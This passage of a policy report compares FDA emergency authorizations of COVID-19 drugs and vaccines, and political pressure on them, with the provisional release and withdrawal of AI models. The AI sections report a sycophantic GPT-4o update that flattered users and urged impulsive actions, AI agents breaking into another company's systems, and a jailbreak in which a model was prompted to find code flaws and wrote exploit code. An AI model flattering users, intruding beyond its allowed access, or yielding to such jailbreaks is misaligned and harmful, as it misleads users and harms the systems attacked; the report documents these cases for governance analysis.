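HHS gave a different account, which Jordan (2020), a Republican congressman, repeated in a letter to the Special Counsel. HHS said that Bright had pushed for "quick and serious consideration" of chloroquine, sought donations of hydroxychloroquine and requested the EUA himself. Jordan also accused Bright of a double standard, because on March 21 BARDA had awarded Regeneron $92 million for its arthritis drug Kevzara. However, that money paid for clinical studies, which hydroxychloroquine lacked.

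Both accounts could be true. BARDA sent the request under Bright's name, but an agency head may sign a request that his superiors want and he does not. Bright's lawyers said the U.S. Office of Special Counsel had made a preliminary finding that HHS broke the law by removing him, according to MedCity News. The office's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) records that HHS and Bright settled in August 2021. The finding and the settlement concern HHS's treatment of Bright and do not establish that anyone improperly influenced FDA.

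Hahn attributed the decision to Woodcock, a career official, and to the need to release the stockpile tablets. The EUA was also narrower than the program Bright described.

According to emails obtained by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Azar told Hahn and Kadlec on March 18 to make sure they were looking at the malaria drugs, after the Fox News host Laura Ingraham mentioned a manufacturer on her program. Three days later Trump tweeted that hydroxychloroquine should "be put in use IMMEDIATELY". The emails also show that on the morning of March 28 the television doctor Mehmet Oz praised the French results to Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, who forwarded his email to Hahn within the hour and added, "We should talk." FDA issued the EUA that day.

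HHS had issued the necessary legal declaration the day before Oz's email, so the email cannot have started the process. The documented pressure consists of the president's public demands and the close interest of senior officials. Given how little evidence FDA had, it is reasonable to infer that this pressure caused the authorization. The inference is hard to test, because the "may be effective" standard was low enough that FDA could have written the same authorization letter under pressure or on its own judgment.

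### Navarro's campaign to restore the authorization

The evidence of pressure is much stronger for the months after the revocation. It comes mainly from a report that the subcommittee's Democratic majority published in August 2022. The majority chose what to include and described its opponents harshly, but the main findings are based on emails and Hahn's testimony.

Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wanted FDA to reauthorize hydroxychloroquine and extend the authorization to outpatients. At his direction, Steven Hatfill, an adjunct assistant professor at George Washington University and full-time White House volunteer, drafted a new EUA request, then chose Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it. Hatfill warned the Henry Ford cardiologist William O'Neill to "NEVER mention the White House together with my name". The request that reached FDA on July 6, 2020 therefore looked like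 an independent medical initiative. The Henry Ford doctors did have their own study and evidently believed in the drug.

Hatfill also worked with the AAPS on a petition, supplied Senator Johnson with material on the drug's supposed benefits, and offered researchers millions of dollars for trials, though the subcommittee found no sign that the government paid for any. In August he outlined a plan for the Justice Department to investigate the NIH panel that wrote the treatment guidelines. He wrote that Navarro could then "pull Hahn in and ask him to re-establish the EUA" because Hahn was "weak and will fold".

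According to Hahn, Navarro replied to FDA that the drug was working and met the statutory standard for an EUA. That claim was untenable for hospital patients after the RECOVERY trial. It was more plausible for outpatients, because the trials of early treatment were still small and the statute counts potential benefits. FDA would therefore have had some legal justification if it had given in.

FDA refused the Henry Ford request and never reissued the authorization. Hahn, who called Navarro's pressure inappropriate, told the subcommittee that the doctors on the White House task force had agreed with the revocation. Johnson reported after meeting Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, that almost nobody else in the administration wanted to be involved with the drug. So FDA was resisting one determined faction rather than a united government. It also had a large randomized trial and a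 published memorandum to support its position, which it had lacked in March.

Navarro's allies had more success inside HHS. In late July, senior officials there drafted a document reminding doctors that they could prescribe the drug off-label. One adviser, Paul Alexander, also wanted to delete the word "serious" from a warning about adverse events.

### Convalescent plasma

Political pressure to authorize convalescent plasma came before any large trial had reported results. In August 2020 NIH officials delayed the decision by objecting that the evidence of benefit was too weak for an EUA. Hahn testified that Francis Collins, the NIH director, told him of Trump's "dismay" at possible obstacles. Trump then accused FDA of belonging to the "deep state" and stalling treatments. On August 22 Hahn called the president to say that FDA was near a decision or had already made one. FDA issued the EUA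 the next day, the eve of the Republican National Convention.

At a White House press conference that evening, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. The figure was actually a relative reduction in deaths, found by comparing patients who received plasma rich in antibodies with patients whose plasma contained few. If 14 of every 100 patients would otherwise have died, a 35 percent reduction would save about five of them. Even this smaller benefit was uncertain, because the comparison included no patients who went without plasma.

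Hahn apologized publicly the next day and acknowledged confusing the two measures. He told the subcommittee that he had not cleared the apology through the administration's usual channels. His press officer had advised him before the event to "[m]essage positive always".

The RECOVERY trial provided the missing comparison in early 2021. Among more than 11,000 hospital patients, 24 percent died within 28 days whether or not they were assigned to plasma. By then FDA had begun to narrow the EUA. In February it limited use to plasma with high antibody levels, given early in the disease or to patients with an impaired antibody response, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates EUA for COVID-19 convalescent plasma* (2021). In December 2021, sixteen months after the original decision, it limited the treatment to patients with weakened immune systems.

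FDA gave plasma full approval for that last group in December 2024. It revoked the EUA on August 27, 2025, at the request of ASPR, the HHS office that had sponsored it. FDA's *EUA Revocation Memo* for plasma explains that few patients still received it under the EUA and that the approved supply was expected to be enough. Plasma's eventual use was very different from the one the president and Hahn had announced.

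FDA's staff might have authorized plasma without any pressure, since such observational data can arguably support a belief that a treatment may work. The timing and the exaggerated claim are harder to explain without pressure.

### The vaccine revocations of August 2025

On the day it revoked the plasma EUA, FDA also revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. By then the Pfizer and Moderna EUAs covered only children under 12, because FDA had approved both vaccines for people 12 and older.

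| Vaccine | Ages the EUA covered | Approved use after August 27, 2025 | Maker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 6 months to 11 years | 65 and over; 5 to 64 at high risk | Objected |
| Moderna | 6 months to 11 years | 65 and over; 6 months to 64 years at high risk | Had stopped making doses under the EUA |
| Novavax | 12 and over | 65 and over; 12 to 64 at high risk | No known plans to distribute under the EUA |

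The revocations reduced access most for healthy children, leaving no COVID-19 vaccine approved or authorized for them at any age. Children under 5 at high risk, meaning those with at least one condition that makes severe COVID-19 more likely, could still get Moderna's vaccine but no longer Pfizer's. Doctors could vaccinate healthy children off-label with an approved product, as ASCP's *FDA May Discontinue Authorization For Pfizer's COVID-19 Vaccine In Children* (2025) noted before the decision.

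FDA revoked the authorizations of all three vaccines under ground (C), the catch-all. Vinayak Prasad, who had succeeded Marks as head of the vaccine center, cited the approval of other vaccines for some of the same children and a large fall in the risk from COVID-19 in the *EUA Revocation Memo* for Pfizer. One estimate put the infection fatality rate at about a tenth of its earlier level. He added that immunity from past infection appeared robust. The *EUA Revocation Memo* for Moderna and the one for Novavax give similar reasons.

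An approved alternative could have justified revocation under ground (B) for high-risk children, but healthy children had none. Ground (C) let the agency avoid the question of alternatives. Prasad did not find that the vaccine had stopped working or that its risks exceeded its benefits in healthy children. He explained why the EUA had become less necessary, but not what harm revoking it would prevent.

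Prasad's evidence was also thin for the children most affected. The fatality estimate came from a study of Austria's whole population. For immunity after infection, he cited an article he had written with FDA commissioner Marty Makary. Many babies who have just turned six months old have never been infected, so immunity in the wider population is a weak reason to withdraw a vaccine from them.

FDA gave notice on July 11, and Pfizer raised three objections on July 28. It feared that children partway through a course of its vaccine would lack clear guidance, that relying on one manufacturer could interrupt supply, and that parents would lose the option of a vaccine with less mRNA per dose. Prasad replied that CDC already published advice on switching between brands, that Pfizer had given no evidence of a shortage at Moderna, and that nobody had compared the two vaccines to show that the lower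 dose was better. These replies are fair, but all three concern children who could receive Moderna's vaccine instead, and neither side discussed what healthy children would do.

Pfizer had asked to keep the authorization through the autumn season, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Weighs Pulling Pfizer's Covid Vaccine for Kids Under Age 5* (2025). But FDA ended it immediately. Two days later, the North Carolina Immunization Program's *Update on COVID-19 Vaccines and Rescission of 2024–25 EUAs* (2025) told providers to stop using the authorized doses, remove them from storage and record them as wasted. By contrast, FDA said it did not intend to object to the use of remaining stocks of plasma.

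Before the decision, Doctors for America warned in *Physicians Urge FDA to Maintain Authorization of Pfizer's COVID-19 Vaccine for Children* (2025) that revocation would endanger young children, undermine trust in FDA and take a choice away from parents. The group called Pfizer's vaccine the only one approved for infants and young children, but it was authorized rather than approved, and FDA had approved Moderna's for high-risk children in July. Republican senators and governors had made a similar argument about choice when discussing hydroxychloroquine and the antibodies.

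Kennedy replied that the vaccines remained available to "all patients who choose them after consulting with their doctors". For a healthy child, this was true only if a doctor would prescribe off-label. *Proposed Intervenors' Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes a stronger argument from Prasad, who wrote that FDA should grant marketing authorization only with "substantial certainty" that benefits outweigh risks, and that the evidence for healthy children fell short. This standard is defensible for ordinary approval, and emergency authorizations are meant to be temporary. But it is much stricter than the EUA standard, and FDA did not apply it in the revocation memoranda.

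Kennedy also gave a political reason that is not in those memoranda. He wrote on X that the EUAs were "once used to justify broad mandates", according to pharmaphorum's *FDA ends emergency COVID authorisations, issues narrow approvals* (2025). RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions* (2025) reported that he said the day's actions fulfilled four promises, including an end to mandates and to the COVID-19 emergency. Neither FDA nor HHS had issued its own statement when RAPS published its article.

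None of this establishes that Kennedy ordered the revocations. He may not have needed to, since Prasad had already argued in print for a narrower vaccine policy. Navarro, by contrast, had to press an FDA commissioner who disagreed with him. An administration that appoints regulators who share its views can get the decision it wants without creating a written record of pressure that a committee could find.

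### Lawsuits and changes in 2026

In the main lawsuit over Kennedy's vaccine policy, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups challenged CDC's vaccine recommendations and Kennedy's replacement of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise CDC. The suit does not challenge the revocations. On March 16, 2026, a federal judge in Boston suspended the new appointments and all the new committee's votes. He found that the appointments had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

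The government appealed, and its lawyers complained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". In August Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. Both sides were still filing papers in the case in September, according to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

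A final victory for the pediatricians would not restore Pfizer's EUA. Anyone who sued over the revocations themselves would first have to overcome the provision that commits EUA decisions to agency discretion.

Kennedy's June 2026 decision to end the COVID-19 declarations has a broader effect than any single revocation, and it did not require FDA to judge any of the products. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* lists six remaining COVID-19 drug authorizations. One is for molnupiravir, which is reserved for high-risk adults who have no suitable alternative. These patients will lose access to it in June 2027 unless FDA approves it first. HHS said that approved treatments are now widely available and that the notice period gives companies time to seek approval, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*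 (2026). That period is a year, compared with the 47 days between FDA's notice to Pfizer and the revocation.

### Safeguards for the regulator's independence

Publishing its standards helped FDA resist political pressure more than once. In September 2020 the agency drafted guidance asking vaccine makers for a median of two months' follow-up after vaccination, which would have pushed any EUA past the November presidential election. Meadows and other White House officials objected, and the guidance stalled for weeks. On October 6, after warning the White House but without asking its permission, FDA published the same advice in an appendix to briefing materials. Companies and the public now knew what FDA wanted, so blocking the formal guidance would achieve little. Meadows called Hahn later that day to say that the guidance was approved.

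Publishing scientific reviews, as GAO recommended in 2020, cannot prevent a bad decision, because the reviews come out with the decision or after it. But it lets outsiders find weak points sooner, as they might have done with the Beijing dosing study. Reviews are most useful when they show what the staff recommended as well as what their superiors decided. In a *Center Director Decisional Memo* on Novavax's approval, Prasad (2025) wrote that he had read the review team's recommendations, then explained his own decision. His vaccine revocation memoranda mention no staff recommendation, so readers cannot tell whether the career reviewers agreed.

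Outside advisory committees can examine the evidence in public before FDA acts, as they did for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Convening them takes time, and the delay matters when a new antibody is waiting but not when an agency is withdrawing a vaccine for reasons other than safety. FDA had almost seven weeks between its notice to Pfizer and the revocation, enough time for a public meeting, but the memoranda do not mention one. A committee protects a regulator only if politicians cannot replace its members at will. In the ACIP case, the pediatricians needed a federal court to stop Kennedy's appointees from voting.

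FDA published its reasons for the vaccine revocations in the Federal Register within about five weeks. The memoranda are useful because they show what FDA left out. But the law does not say what the reasons must contain. Congress could require FDA, whenever it relies on ground (C), to state which patients will lose access, what they can use instead and what harm the revocation prevents. Such a requirement would not have slowed the antibody restrictions much, since FDA had ready answers to all three questions, but it would have forced Prasad to directly address the case of healthy children.

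The 2020 cases also suggest a rule that every EUA request name the people who drafted it and any government official who asked for it. HHS agencies sponsored both the hydroxychloroquine and the plasma EUAs, so the department that houses FDA was also the applicant. Hatfill concealed his part in the Henry Ford request. Under such a rule, FDA's reviewers would at least have known who was behind each request.

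## Provisional release of AI systems: existing powers and proposals

Provisional deployment of an AI system means releasing it on incomplete evidence, under conditions and with a power to withdraw it. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are released on incomplete evidence, because developers test them first but cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet, so they can later add safeguards or switch a model off. Governments have only recently gained or claimed the power to require either step.

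No US statute gives an agency the kind of authority over AI models that the FDA has over drugs. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, 2026) calls the US government's combination of a voluntary program and export controls a "de facto AI model licensing system". In the European Union, a statute lets regulators act against a model already on the market.

### The US executive order of June 2026

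President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

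The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release and specifies no consequence if officials object to what they find. It states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under its terms, the government may examine a model early if the developer agrees, but may not block its release.

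Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

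Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test questions classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the government will review their model. This seems sensible. Developers could train a model to pass tests they had seen, but that is no reason to keep the threshold secret.

### European powers since August 2, 2026

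The EU's AI Act puts obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further obligations on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". Companies do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

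The power to withdraw a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its obligations under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second of these requires a serious and substantiated concern. A withdrawal or recall, the most drastic measure, need only meet the article's general condition that it be necessary and appropriate. The Commission therefore has wide discretion, much as FDA does under its catch-all ground for revoking an EUA.

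Providers have some protection against a hasty decision. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. A recital of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance, which normally include a chance to be heard. The recital also allows the AI Office to bring in independent experts for evaluations.

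The office will probably need them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit that small would struggle to examine every frontier model closely, and where it couldn't, the office would have to rely on what the developer or a competitor told it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

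Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the US government forced Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to take two versions of a commercial AI model off the market. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
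| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It did not mention US citizens, but it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It therefore withdrew access for all users, including US citizens, though its older models stayed available.

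The government may have tried persuasion first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Axios quoted an official saying the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models but was unsuccessful".

#### The stated ground

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

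News reports differed on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, presented the risk of diversion as his reason. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reported that he "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". Both can be accurate, because Lutnick named the type of risk that the regulation requires but apparently did not explain what about these models created it.

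The legal basis was also new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown concedes that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

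#### The evidence disclosed

Commerce did not publish the evidence behind its decision, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, the letter contained no specifics and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The technique "essentially" consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

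Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

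Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, since the other models were already in use. Spencer Fane also notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The comparison with weaker models is not conclusive, however, because Mythos 5, by Anthropic's description, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. An official could reasonably have worried that one small gap in the safeguards would lead attackers to a larger one. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole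 class of harmful behavior.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny a story that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

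According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, this is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, unless CAISI changed its mind or the concern was not about the safeguards. The public cannot tell, because the description of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for the missing information on June 18 in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard and had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler told the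 July hearing that the order had not gone through interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need it.

#### The terms of return

Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex named the organizations. Restoring access to Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger depended on who used the model, because Commerce could check a short list of organizations but not the general public.

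Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls entirely, in exchange for Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." As Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are undisclosed.

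Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

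Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff for testing. These promises cover much more than the flaw that led to the order, and are close to what the executive order had invited companies to offer voluntarily.

### From one order to a licensing practice

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

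The Center for American Progress article argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that developers had now learned that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its maker ignores the process in the executive order. The program is legally voluntary, but developers who decline to take part face the threat of those restrictions.

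Still, one request that a company accepted and one order against another company are limited evidence of a system. Conner also allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. His main objection is to the lack of rules. Without them, a president could favor one company over another or demand changes to a model's output, and nobody outside would know. He notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Department of Defense's decision to designate the company a "supply chain risk."

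Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. A formal law would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. If courts treat a model's software or output as protected speech, the government will probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and will have to bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

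### Arguments about drug-style approval

The executive order and the export controls developed while there was no agreement on how a licensing system should work. Scholars had been debating the question since at least 2023, often using FDA as the example. Under a drug-style system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had reviewed legally required tests and found them good enough.

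In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell describe several ways in which approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly. The product is difficult to define. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms, and harms can spread to people who never used the model. Responsibility is divided among the companies that train a model, adapt it and build products on it. They do not reject approval altogether, and think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

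Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why the product is hard to define. They are one model with two sets of safeguards, and Commerce treated them differently on June 26. Adding the new classifier changed what Fable 5 would do without changing the underlying model. A drug tablet stays the same after FDA reviews it, but a regulator that approved the June 9 version of Fable 5 would have to decide whether the July 1 version needed a new approval.

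One response is to regulate what people do with a model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, found in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA-style rules are better suited to particular applications than to the general-purpose base models underneath them. FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and a regulator can likewise ask whether an AI tool for reading X-rays works. That question has no clear meaning for a model that can write poetry and debug software. But regulating applications can miss dangerous abilities that belong to the base model. The hacking skill that worried Commerce was not part of any one application, so a regulator of medical or financial tools would have had no reason to look for it.

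Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop took a more favorable view of FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They compared foundation models, as these general-purpose systems are also called, with the riskiest medical devices. FDA deals with the makers of such devices throughout development, has broad access to their data and monitors the products after approval. Stein and Dunlop wanted AI regulators to have similar access, and developers to bear the burden of showing that their models are safe. They argued in part that a company needing approval has to produce evidence it might otherwise never gather. The June dispute supports this point, since both sides were arguing over a jailbreak report from a third company.

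*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A rule about how a company tests and secures its work would not need to define where one model ends and the next begins, but it would not settle who decides when a particular release has gone wrong.

Others object to any approval requirement because it would delay useful products. Economists have long made this argument about FDA. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. The June executive order begins with a similar refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Ball and Ramakrishnan describe advocates of use-based rules as wanting developers to be free to experiment without licenses and "thickets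 of technical standards".

The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime, as it did with sotrovimab. Most of Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model for 19 days. People defending computer systems with Mythos 5 lost more, because it had no equal. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. For them, removing the model may have increased the risk that Commerce wanted to reduce.

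Anthropic also argued in June that if regulators recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would be useful, but the companies are writing the standard for jailbreaks of their own models, and so far it is only a guide to their own responses.

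Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports binding rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a full day to greet another tree. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable.

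Amodei's plan would apply earlier than a requirement for approval before release, much like FDA's control over clinical trials. A company needs the agency's permission to test a new drug on people long before it can sell it. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. But a large company such as Anthropic can absorb the cost of audits and waiting periods more easily than a small one, so Amodei has a stake in his proposals. They have "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

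None of these proposals uses emergency authorization as a template for AI. Those that borrow from FDA use its ordinary approval of drugs and devices, and the comparison with EUAs is this report's own. Conner's temporary power to restrict a model comes closest to the power to withdraw an EUA, but he does not pair it with a lower standard for early release. US practice in the summer of 2026 had some features of both early release and withdrawal. GPT-5.6 went to a limited group before the public, and Fable 5 returned on conditions that Commerce can revoke by letter.

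## Whether fast withdrawal could work for AI systems

The Commerce Department can stop the use of an AI model by letter, much as FDA can with a drug that has only an EUA. This power limits harm only if someone finds the failure and can trace it to the product, and if the withdrawal reaches the copies in use. It works better when the harm stops once use stops and people have a substitute. An emergency should also justify the risk of early use. The drug cases met these conditions unevenly, and AI systems meet some of them better than the drugs did and others much worse. How well an AI system meets them depends largely on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers (a hosted model) or lets people download its weights.

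### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had its A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off, but OpenAI went with the test results. It had no launch test for sycophancy,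 although its own guidelines discouraged the behavior and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so OpenAI had something close to the randomized trial that FDA lacked in March 2020. But OpenAI's test measured approval and return visits rather than whether users were better off, much as the French hydroxychloroquine study measured virus in swabs rather than deaths. The update's training had also used a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

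User complaints exposed the fault within days. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the release began.

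Although OpenAI withdrew the bad update in five days, the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, so the sycophancy lasted more than four months.

### An outside source of evidence

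FDA learned that hydroxychloroquine had failed when the RECOVERY trial, which did not depend on the US authorization, reported its results. To judge whether the antibodies still worked, it could use CDC's surveillance of variants. AI systems have some outside evaluators, but none of them routinely collects results from models in use.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a policy research group, concludes that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. The public learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves, and companies breached by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, for instance by browsing the web or running code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California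 officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation.

Where reporting rules do apply, the deadlines are short. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list them. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. There is no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

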